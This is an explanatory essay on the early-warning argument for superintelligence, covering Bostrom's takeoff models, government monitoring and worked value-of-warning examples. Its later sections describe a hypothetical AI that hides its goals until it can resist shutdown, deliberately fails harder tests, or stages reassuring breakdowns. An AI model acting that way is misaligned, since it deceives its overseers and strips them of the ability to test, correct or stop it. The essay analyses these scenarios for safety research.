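# The early-warning argument for superintelligence: why advance notice matters, what could give it, and when it fails

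## What the early-warning argument says

The early-warning argument holds that humanity would benefit from learning in advance, preferably years ahead, that somebody is about to build a machine far more intelligent than people. It comes from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) begins with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant to help build their nests and defend them. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, suggests working out how to tame an owl before bringing one home. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that the taming can wait. Bostrom leaves the ending open and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

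Bostrom never sets out the argument under one name, so any statement of it is a reconstruction. It runs roughly as follows. Making a superintelligent system safe is hard and may take years. Machines may go quickly from about human ability to far beyond it, so safety work begun only then may not finish in time. A failure may leave nobody able to try again. Most of the work therefore has to be done before the danger arrives, and people who know early that it is coming can do more of it. The claims about difficulty, speed and finality are Bostrom's, but a reconstruction has to add that the safety work takes calendar time that more money cannot simply replace, that signs of the danger appear early enough to be useful, and that the people who see them will act.

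Suppose the sparrows need two years to learn how to tame an owl, and a chick grows too strong to handle three months after it hatches. If they start learning on the day it hatches, they finish 21 months too late. They therefore need a warning sign at least 21 months before the egg hatches. A warning sign is an observation that raises the probability that the danger, or a step towards it, is near. The time between the sign and the danger is the lead time.

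An early warning is valuable when it changes what somebody does. Some preparations don't need one. Bostrom thinks the prospect of machine superintelligence would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were known to be only moderately small, and that is probably reason enough to begin easy preparations now. But other measures, such as halting a profitable project or asking rival states to accept inspectors, demand too much to be taken on a bare possibility. The decision to take them could depend on knowing whether the danger is three years away or thirty.

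### The terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else falls well short of this definition. A plausible candidate would be a system that outdid the best people at chemistry, contract law, programming and persuasion.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Bostrom (2002) gives an example of failure in *Existential Risks*. People ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into one enormous computer to work on it, killing the person who asked. The machine works as built, but its makers have mistakenly given it a means, more computing power, as a final goal. Bostrom's wider term, the control problem, also covers limiting what a system can do, for instance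 by cutting it off from the internet.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. If a laboratory had a system as able as a capable engineer one January and a superintelligence the next January, the takeoff would have lasted a year. People disagree about how long it would take. In 2014, Bostrom compared advancing machine intelligence to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station without slowing.

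An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. For example, one system finds a cheaper way to train its successor, which is a better researcher and so finds the next saving sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by more than twenty researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a rough scale for this, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. An explosion is different from a takeoff, which could consist of thirty years of ordinary human research. An explosion could also begin among systems still worse than people at most things, then peter out.

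A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or system to dominate the world. The American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945 may have come close, though the stockpile was small at first and nobody tested whether the monopoly was enough. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. An AI system could do irreparable harm without gaining such an advantage, for example by destroying itself along with most of humanity.

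### Good's machine and its proviso

The idea of the explosion is much older than Bostrom's book. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

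"Unquestionably" is too strong, because even if a machine designs better than people do, each further improvement may be much harder to find. Chan and colleagues list what could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs. They think the loop could overcome these obstacles, but call the evidence for this preliminary and sometimes mixed.

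The proviso at the end deserves more attention than the explosion. Good would have people ask the machine how to control it, which works if the machine is already docile. If it is not, its advice is worth little, and people must have learned how to control it some other way beforehand. Bostrom, who quotes the passage, draws much the same lesson. He hopes that by the time people can set off an intelligence explosion, they will also have the greater mastery that may be needed to survive it. He adds that the pioneers of AI, who expected human-level machines soon, mostly did not consider that machines might surpass human level or that their work might carry risks.

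A person can accept the early-warning argument and still want superintelligence built. Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. In 2002 Bostrom also thought an early arrival desirable, because a superintelligence could help against other dangers (he was thinking mainly of self-replicating nanotechnology) and people will have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Anyone who wants it early has, if anything, more use for advance notice, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

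### Why learning from failure may be unavailable

When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and work out what failed, and airlines then change the part or procedure on every other aircraft of that type. A new medicine goes to a few volunteers before it goes to millions, and if it harms them, the trial stops. Learning from failures this way has saved many lives. It works only if the failure is small compared with what survives it, someone can find the cause, and people are still in charge of the next attempt.

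Bostrom's 2002 paper is about dangers that don't meet those conditions. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently limit what that life could become. He argues that human attitudes to risk come from long experience with other hazards, such as dangerous animals, car accidents, Chernobyl, Bhopal, earthquakes, epidemics and two world wars. These disasters have happened many times and left survivors who could adjust. He calls the reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", "unworkable" for existential risks. He asks instead for both foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept its moral and economic downsides.

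The same paper discusses asteroid impacts, for which early warning would work almost ideally. An asteroid big enough to end human life would probably be more than a kilometre across, and perhaps three to ten. If astronomers detected one in time, Bostrom thinks, people would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear-armed rocket. Smaller impacts also help researchers estimate how often large ones occur. Almost none of this applies to superintelligence. Nobody can calculate its arrival date as they could from an asteroid's orbit, there is no agreed remedy, and Bostrom notes that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence might also change its behaviour because someone is watching it.

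A fair objection is that the first serious failure of an advanced AI need not be the last. Bostrom himself, in his entry on badly programmed superintelligence, writes that the machine annihilates humankind "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Without that power, engineers could presumably switch it off and try again. Chan and colleagues add that systems may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyber operations long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. On this view, people will get warning shots, meaning harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a larger danger, and will learn from them much as they learned from crashes.

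That may turn out to be right, but only if the lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones. Bostrom argues that they might not, because a system could behave well only while people can still stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn. A long record of surviving other dangers doesn't settle the question either, because new man-made dangers are, as Bostrom puts it in *Existential Risk*, "threats we have no track record of surviving". The early-warning argument requires only that people *may* be unable to learn from failure. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk that people ran, because they had to decide based on what they knew then.

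### What a warning may announce

A warning can be news that a dangerous capability is near, that progress is accelerating, or that a system has goals its makers did not want, and any of these can arrive without the others.

A capability warning shows what machines can do, as when a system finishes in an hour what takes a skilled programmer a month. Such a system may have come from steady progress, and its goals may be acceptable. Its ability may also be limited mostly to programming, so a capability warning should name the field it concerns.

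News that progress is accelerating changes estimates of when milestones will arrive. In a hypothetical case, a milestone that is eight years away at the present pace would be two years away if the pace quadrupled and stayed there. Every estimate of lead time based on the old pace would then be too long, which is dangerous because people would have less time to prepare than they thought. Yet the systems driving the acceleration could still be far from superintelligence, and progress could slow again as the easy discoveries run out.

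Unwanted goals can show up in quite weak systems. For example, a customer-service program might raise its satisfaction score by deleting complaints. The program poses no threat, but its makers can still learn something from it about how they trained it. A very capable system that shows no unwanted goals is more worrying, because it may have none or it may be hiding them.

Chan and colleagues draw similar distinctions when they propose what AI companies should report to governments and auditors. To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, they want data on bottlenecks such as computing power and on the returns to research effort. To detect its onset, they want data such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of efficiency improvements. For loss of control, they ask how companies oversee the systems they use internally and what incidents have occurred.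 The first two categories concern acceleration, before and after it starts, and none is simply about a capability being near. The separation is still sound, because a company could look reassuring in one category and alarming in another.

### Evidence and alarm

A warning sign can be strong evidence without prompting anyone to act. How far it should change people's beliefs depends on how much more probable the observation is if the danger is near than if it is not. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a 10% chance to superintelligence within five years, then sees a result that is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%. A demonstration that was equally likely either way should leave the probability at 10%, however spectacular it was.

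An alarm can change what people do even when it carries little information. The bell in an office building often rings for a drill or burnt toast, but it makes it acceptable for everyone to leave together. In writing on AI, a "fire alarm" means a signal with that social effect, whether or not it is strong evidence. People have disagreed since 2017 about whether AI will ever have one.

People have heard failed forecasts of human-level AI for decades, which gives them some excuse for ignoring a new warning. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. Bostrom observed in 2014 that forecasters had been expecting intelligent machines in about twenty years ever since the 1940s. He took this to show that the pioneers had underestimated the difficulties, which leaves open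 how large the remaining ones are.

As a rule of thumb, Bostrom also writes, most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. If that holds for superintelligence, signs should exist years in advance, but at first in places where few people can see them. Chan and colleagues write that much of the relevant data is already visible only inside the companies that are automating their own research, and that outsiders could miss a good deal of that automation.

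Even good public evidence may not be enough. Bostrom points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union "was predicted but occurred nevertheless". Writing about nanotechnology, he warns that democracies will find it difficult to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the stakes, and that waiting for one is not an option "because it might itself be the end". For AI, Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Governments would have to decide beforehand which observations would trigger which measures, while the evidence is still weak and the measures still look expensive.

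## 2014: why Bostrom's account makes lead time valuable

The value of earlier evidence depends on how long the safety work takes, how quickly the danger grows and how many resources preparation requires. Bostrom discusses all of these in *Superintelligence*, though in separate chapters and mostly for other purposes. The argument runs as follows, with the missing steps added.

1. People have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists, and apply the solution to that very system. Bostrom argues this in chapter 9.
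2. Solving it will probably take a long time, and nobody knows how long. He calls the problem difficult in his preface, and chapter 14 contains an argument that people will need a period of serious preparation. The uncertainty about its length is supplied.
3. The takeoff may be short. He argues this in chapter 4.
4. Preparing is costly. Chapter 9 covers the cost of safeguards inside a project. The cost of public measures, such as inspections or a halt, is supplied.
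5. Information that comes early enough to change what people do is therefore worth having, and worth some expense. This conclusion is supplied too.

### Why the safety work has to come first

Bostrom argues in chapter 9 that small trials and gradual release won't make a superintelligence safe, because a system that can plan might behave well in tests whatever its goals. Some method of control must therefore be in place before the system becomes superintelligent. He writes in the preface that a later repair would fail because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

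In chapter 8, Bostrom separates benign failures from malignant ones. A project fails benignly if it runs out of money or if its system stops improving well short of superintelligence, and he expects many such failures. A malignant failure takes away the chance to try again, so there can be at most one. He adds that only a project that got most things right could build a system powerful enough to cause one. A project heading for disaster could therefore have much the same run of good results as a safe one.

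Nobody has a good estimate of how long a solution would take. In the fable, the two or three sparrows who stay behind to study owl-taming find it exceedingly hard, especially without an owl to practise on. This difficulty complicates the case for starting early, because if researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous kind, a year of early work may achieve less than a month near the end. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage still thought serious research should start at once, even if highly intelligent systems were decades away, because the problem is so large. He also thought nobody could implement any of the better solutions soon.

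*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, sets out the argument in chapter 14 that somebody should start building superintelligence early. Reducing the risk requires a period of serious preparation, which will begin only when large parts of society take the prospect seriously. They will do so only once a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. An effort that starts earlier starts from cruder technology, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to prepare. The weak point is the claim that only a large research effort will get society's attention. If a reliable warning sign could do the same, preparation could begin without anyone starting to build sooner.

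In chapter 9, Bostrom describes some drawbacks of preparing. Background checks, auditors and independent monitors guard against disloyal employees, but they add staff, hinder creativity and slow a project down, and a project in a close race may skimp on them. Confining the machine more tightly also makes it less useful, and a completely isolated system would be close to useless. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) add in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a race could make developers less willing to accept delays while they install and test control methods. It could also rule out methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse.

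### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In chapter 4, Bostrom defines a takeoff as beginning when a machine roughly matches the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information and tools available in 2014. Later it matches the combined ability of all humanity. The takeoff is complete when the machine is vastly more intelligent than humanity as a whole, a level he calls strong superintelligence.

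A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so people could try one approach after another, train new experts, organise campaigns, and negotiate enforceable treaties. If secure infrastructure or mass surveillance of AI researchers turned out to be necessary, states could put it in place. Bostrom thinks better solutions would gradually become apparent and make most earlier preparations obsolete.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond but little time to analyse the situation or solve hard coordination problems. They couldn't build new political systems or surveillance regimes, though they could use existing ones. Bostrom expects turbulence, and gives the example of laid-off workers protesting as cheap digital minds flood the labour market. This turbulence might hinder a sensible response or make people accept more radical solutions than they would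 in calmer times.

A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. People might lose before anyone noticed anything unusual, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. At the slower end of this range, someone might have time for an action like opening the "nuclear suitcase", as Bostrom puts it, but only if it was simple or planned in advance.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, illustrates the difference between slow and fast takeoffs with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Developers now patch these weaknesses in the next version of the model. They could keep doing so in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix them all before release. CeSIA also points out that what the researcher Paul Christiano called a "slow" takeoff in 2018 is by no means slow.

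The speed of a takeoff would also affect whether outsiders heard about it in time to act. Bostrom expects news of a slow takeoff to get out well before it ends. A moderate one could stay secret, for instance inside a covert military programme. A fast one would be over before outsiders could react, but he notes that they might still intervene before it began if they believed a project was close to success.

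The value of a warning therefore depends on when it comes and how fast the takeoff is. In a slow takeoff, people learn a good deal as it unfolds, so notice given before the start adds comparatively little. In a fast takeoff, nearly all the useful notice has to come before the start. In a moderate takeoff, a warning that comes after the start can still be of some use if institutions able to act on it already exist.

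### Optimization power, recalcitrance and the crossover

Nothing as large as a fast or moderate takeoff has happened before, and Bostrom grants that the historical base rate is zero. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He nevertheless thinks a slow takeoff improbable, and he explains why with an equation:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

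Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. In an invented example, ten units of effort divided by a recalcitrance of five gives two units of improvement a month. If the effort doubles and the recalcitrance halves, the rate rises to eight units a month. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative, since nobody has specified how to measure the quantities in it.

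Recalcitrance often rises as people use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once a machine reaches human level. One is a "content overhang", a store of existing knowledge that the machine has not yet absorbed. He imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads enormously faster, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Another is a "hardware overhang", in which enough computers already exist to run many copies of the new software at great speed. A program that ran on one personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. A third is that programmers might have been missing a single key insight, and finding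 it could take the system from below human level to far above it.

Optimization power would probably grow at the same time. At first people would supply the increase, because a promising system attracts researchers and money. Later the system might do most of the work on itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system contributes more optimization power than the project and the rest of the world combined, or O(system) > O(project) + O(world).

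He works through two simple cases. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the system applies all its intelligence, *I*, to improving itself. Its intelligence then grows at a rate of *I*/*k* for some constant *k*. This growth is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the one before.

In the second case, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's capability, *I*. At first people supply a constant effort, *c*, and capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system contributes as much effort as people do, and from then on capability grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes about 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. The formula gives an infinite value at 18 months, so it must stop applying before then, and Bostrom says physical limits would intervene. He offers both cases only as illustrations.

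The second case shows how a trend could mislead people who rely on it for warning. Someone who charted the system's capability before the crossover would see it double every 18 months and might reasonably expect that to continue. They couldn't tell from the chart how much of the work the system was doing, a share that researchers began trying to measure in 2025 and 2026.

Two other examples in chapter 4 have the same implication. Suppose an AI has one part for specialised problems and another for general reasoning, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. The general part could improve for years without changing the system's overall performance, as long as it remained the worse of the two. Once it overtook the specialised part, performance would begin to climb quickly, even with no increase in effort. In the other example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people regard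 everything below a dull human as "dumb" and so underrate the progress machines make there. The step from the village idiot to Einstein may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, though it looks enormous to people. Testing general reasoning separately would help with the first problem, and a finer scale below human level would help with the second.

### How strong is the case for a fast takeoff?

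Many readers found this the least convincing part of the book. In *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group, Grace (2014) restated the argument in ten steps, added the assumptions it seemed to rely on, and said she did not think it held. She thought the most controversial assumption was that rapid improvement before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or soon lead to the crossover.

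Grace used Google to show how far off a crossover can be. Suppose the company made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company would save 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get strong feedback only if it supplied most of what its employees need to work. Grace also found surprisingly little relationship between government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around the early 1980s, and several measures of technical progress. This is one example, which she didn't investigate further, but it counts against assuming that more money will quickly bring faster progress.

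A commenter on Grace's notes calls the case for faster over slower takeoffs "weak". The commenter argues that developers would probably have used up the hardware and content overhangs before a system reached human level, and that each overhang gives only a single boost. The commenter adds that more interest in a project would not bring it close to rivaling the rest of the world in producing what it needs to improve. The commenter thinks the chapter gives too little reason to expect a fast takeoff, but does not rule one out.

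Later events have supported the critics on the content overhang. Another comment asked why a machine able to read so quickly would not already have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of the text on the web, while the models were still well below human level at most things. A future system will therefore already have read much of that text. It may still improve rapidly by learning to make better use of what it has read, but that is less certain.

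Others attacked different steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the idea of a single missing insight "grossly implausible", given sixty years of slow and steady progress and the complexity of human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks with many separate tools, so there is no one place to improve it, and one project is unlikely to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that intelligence might run into a wall of complexity. Bengio observed that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

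These objections seriously weaken the claim that a slow takeoff is improbable. Bostrom is confident near the start of chapter 4, but by its end he concludes only that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely and that nobody can exclude a slow one. The argument for early warning needs even less than that. It requires only that the takeoff be shorter than the time needed for the safety work, and a moderate takeoff of a year or two could well be. Bengio's wall would weaken the argument more, because if progress stopped near human level there would be no superintelligence to warn about.

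### Would governments notice?

In chapter 5 Bostrom asks whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming. In 2014 he thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone believed that superintelligence was imminent. If prestigious scientists came to think it had a substantial chance of arriving soon, he expected the major agencies to start monitoring the people and groups involved. A state might then nationalise a promising project at home, and a powerful one might steal or destroy a project abroad. So a warning that gives safety researchers another year could also start a scramble for the technology.

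The difficulty of monitoring depends on its purpose. An agency could track the leading project by watching a few of the best-funded ones, but to prevent all unauthorised work it would have to watch a great many small groups and individuals. Most researchers capable of the work leave visible trails, such as papers, conference talks, degrees and messages to one another. But a project could be disguised as ordinary software development, and then only a careful reading of its code would reveal its purpose. Few people have the skill for that, so an agency could examine only a few suspects.

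Watching the leading project could matter a great deal. Bostrom imagines two projects, one six months ahead of the other. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. An agency watching only the rival would see a system that still depended mostly on human engineers, and would learn of the danger too late.

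Bostrom considers AI software harder to monitor than whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Emulation might take an industrial park with hundreds of fast scanning machines, which would be difficult to hide. He wrote that AI research requires only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper. That is no longer true of the leading companies, which train their systems in very large data centres. By Bostrom's reasoning, this makes them easier to find. But an outsider who knows where a data centre is may still not know how close the system inside it is to superintelligence.

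Emulation also offers clearer signs of progress. Bostrom expects a steady series of advances before the key breakthrough. A team that emulated an insect's brain, which he picks out as a milestone, could make a decent guess at how hard it would be to emulate a human brain, and a team that emulated a mouse's brain could estimate the remaining distance quite precisely. AI researchers may have no comparable way to judge how far they have to go. He compares them to people in dense jungle who seem lost until a breakthrough shows them the finishing line in a clearing a few steps away. Emulation's advantage applies mostly before takeoff. Bostrom thinks programmers might find the first working human emulation much easier to improve than it had been to create, so the takeoff itself could still be quick.

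Agencies might also fail for ordinary reasons. Officials can be slow to grasp a development that outsiders already understand. Respectable people might avoid the subject if it gained a reputation for hype or became part of a religious or political dispute. Companies might lobby against talk that threatened their profits. Bostrom concludes that nobody can rule out a total intelligence failure, and thinks it especially likely if the breakthrough comes before the issue is prominent.

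Good intelligence might still not persuade the people in charge. Bostrom recalls that the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the Manhattan Project had reached full scale, and so did his successor, Harry Truman. The government acted despite its leaders' doubts, but it was being asked to build something. Persuading it to stop or delay a promising project might well be harder.

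### What a warning is worth: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows when a warning is worth paying for. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within some period. Preparing costs 2, and preparing early enough prevents a loss of 5 if it arrives.

Without a signal, preparing has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and costs 2, so nobody prepares. If a perfect signal arrives early, people prepare only in the 20% of cases where the danger is real, and gain 5 − 2 = 3. In the other 80% they spend nothing. The signal is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is the most anyone should pay for it.

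If the same perfect signal arrives late, preparing can avert only 1.25 but still costs 2. People then do better not to prepare, even though they know for certain that the danger is real. The late signal is therefore worth nothing, although it is just as accurate as the early one.

A signal's value also depends on its accuracy. With these numbers, preparing makes sense only if the danger is more than 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, likely, so a signal has value only if it can move people's estimate across that threshold. Suppose an early alarm always sounds when the danger is real but also sounds in 20% of the cases where it isn't. It then sounds in 36% of all cases, and the danger is real in about 56% of those. People should still act on it, but its value falls to 0.2 × 5 − 0.36 × 2 = 0.28. If it sounded in more than 37.5% of the cases where the danger isn't real, people would do better to ignore it.

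If preparation instead averts a loss of 50, people should prepare even without a signal, because the expected benefit is 10 and the cost is 2, a net gain of 8. A perfect early signal would raise the net gain to 0.2 × 48 = 9.6. The extra 1.6 is the cost saved in the 80% of cases where nothing arrives. But waiting for a signal could be a serious mistake. If it came late and left time to avert only a quarter of the loss, or 12.5, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 10.5 = 2.1, compared with 8 from preparing at once.

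The potential loss Bostrom has in mind is human extinction, so cheap preparations such as funding control research belong with the second set of numbers. Early information is worth most for a measure like a long halt to AI development, which grows more expensive every month and which a state may be unable to sustain for long. In 2026, Bostrom took up the question of when to pause.

### How long a warning lasts: an illustration

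How much time a warning gives depends on how fast capability grows and how far below the danger level the warning comes. If capability doubles at a constant rate, then:

**lead time = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ warning level)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the warning and the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the warning comes when a system has a quarter of the dangerous level of capability, so two doublings remain. The lead time is eight months if each doubling takes four months, but only four weeks if each takes two weeks.

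The two-week figure comes from chapter 1. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on such extrapolations, and the figure describes an economy, so it serves here only as an example of extremely fast growth.

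Testing and decision-making use up some of the lead time. If developers test a system every three months, it might cross the warning level the day after a test, and nobody would know for almost three months. If a government then takes four months to decide what to do, only about one of the original eight months remains to act. With two-week doublings, the entire four weeks could pass between tests. Weekly tests and a decision within two weeks would leave one week, enough to carry out an existing plan but hardly enough to make one.

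Each halving of the warning level adds one doubling time of notice, which is four months in the slower case and two weeks in the faster one. To get eight months' notice of a capability that doubled every two weeks, people would have to give warning when it was below a hundred-thousandth of the danger level. It is hard to imagine anyone recognising the danger that early, or convincing others of it.

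The formula also gives too long a lead time if the doublings speed up. In Bostrom's second growth case, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. Suppose people set the warning at the crossover and the danger level is four times higher. Counting two doublings, they would expect 36 months of notice, but on his curve they would get about 12. A fourfold rise from 250 to 1,000 times the crossover level would take a little over two days on the same curve.

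The obvious remedy is to lower the warning level, but this would cause more false alarms. The further a system is from the danger level, the more likely it is that progress will stall or that somebody will solve the problem in the meantime. With four-month doublings, an alarm set at a sixteenth of the danger level would give sixteen months' notice, twice as long as one set at a quarter. But if it sounded in half of the harmless cases, people with the first set of numbers above would be right to ignore it.

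## 2014: why good behaviour may be no evidence of safety

The lead-time formula works only if somebody can measure how capable a system is. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this may not be possible, because a system able to plan could have an interest in seeming friendlier or weaker than it is. Its testers would then get their warning late or never.

The reasoning behind the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until nobody can stop it, goes roughly like this:

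1. A developer builds a system that can plan, and by mistake gives it a goal that people would reject if they saw where it led.
2. The system comes to understand that people are watching it, and that they would shut it down or change it if they knew what it was aiming at.
3. It therefore serves its goal best by cooperating, since people give a cooperative system more computing power and more freedom.
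4. A system with acceptable goals cooperates as well, so observers see the same behaviour from both.
5. Eventually the system with the unwanted goal becomes strong enough to resist. It has nothing more to gain from cooperating, and it stops.

Some embezzlers work the same way. A clerk who plans to rob his employer handles the petty cash honestly for two years because an auditor counts it every week. An honest clerk's record would look the same, so the employer can't tell from the counts which clerk to trust and may put the dishonest one in sole charge of the accounts.

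*Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways in which a system's best strategy changes as it grows stronger. A weak system does better by trading with others than by fighting them, until it is strong enough that it may be able to take what it wants. It also has to look friendly so that its operators leave it alone, until it can resist them. These two strengths can develop at different times. A system that had copied itself to thousands of computers might be impossible to switch off long before it could seize anything by force, and it might keep trading peacefully in the meantime.

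In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the chapter, Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly. A system might not try to survive if it expected its makers to replace it with another that had a similar goal. It might instead break down in an interesting way that reassured them. The engineers who examined the failure would think they had learned something and would trust the next system more.

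A turn can also happen without any deceit at first. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way it can do this is to give good answers, be pleasant company and earn money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The system hid nothing during earlier tests, but the testers were still wrong about what it would do later, because they had only seen it when it could please the sponsor only by serving him.

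Systems could hide their abilities as well as their intentions. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI that underreports its progress and deliberately fails some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm too soon. If a system showed only half its real capability, lead time would shrink by one doubling time.

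### Fewer accidents, more confidence

Bostrom imagines how a reasonable public might miss the danger. Over years or decades, AI systems take over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck drives into oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace the accident to the machine's error of judgement. Some people call for regulation, others call for smarter machines that make fewer mistakes, and a few predict catastrophe. As engineers improve the machines, cars crash less often and drones kill fewer bystanders. From these statistics, people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI.

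Then a group of researchers begins to get promising results with general machine intelligence. They keep their system in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, and gradually make it more intelligent. Its behaviour inspires more confidence at every stage.

By this point in Bostrom's story, anyone who still objects is in a weak position. Earlier alarmists predicted intolerable harm from robots and were wrong every time. Large industries depend on the technology, governments consider it vital to their economies and armies, and prestigious scientists have built careers on it. Researchers have worked towards this moment for most of a century and are not going to stop now. The system has also passed its tests. The researchers let it out of the sandbox, and the story ends in doom.

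The statistics in the story are correct, but they measure how often machines make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars go from eight serious crashes per hundred million kilometres to one. The drop shows that the cars judge distances and speeds much better than they used to, but not what a much more capable machine would do if it had its own goal and nobody could overrule it, because no car was ever in that position. Greater intelligence reduces harm from incompetence but increases the harm a system can do by competently pursuing the wrong goal, and the accident figures include no cases of that.

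Bostrom's summary is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The public in his story expects smarter systems to keep being safer even after the cause of that trend has stopped operating. The mistake is easy to make because people who trust the trend are right until then. Doubters also have no figures of their own, because any they could collect would come from systems too weak to resist.

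The story is invented and gives no reason to think events will follow it. People would also see a long run of improving safety if all went well.

### What a passed test is worth: an illustration

To see how much a good test result should reassure anyone, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new system has a 70% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being openly unsafe and failing the test, and a 10% chance of being unsafe but passing every test of this kind.

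The system passes. This rules out the 20 that fail and leaves 80, of which 70 are safe. The probability that it is safe rises from 70% to 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%.

The researchers run the test again, and the system passes again. All 80 of the remaining systems were certain to pass, so the second result rules none of them out, and the probability stays at 87.5% however many more times the system passes.

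Repeated tests usually add evidence. If the 30 unsafe systems each had an even chance of failing every time, one pass would raise the probability of safety to about 82%, two would raise it to 90%, and five to nearly 99%. People are used to that kind of test. A faulty brake behaves the same whether or not a mechanic is testing it, so if it holds a hundred times it is probably sound. A laboratory that reports ten thousand successful trials of an AI system may be relying on the same intuition, even though those trials provide little more evidence than a single one.

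How strongly good behaviour supports safety depends on how many of the 30 unsafe systems could pass every test. If only one could, a pass would raise the probability of safety from 70% to 98.6%. Good behaviour would be no evidence of safety only if all 30 could pass, which would leave the probability at 70%.

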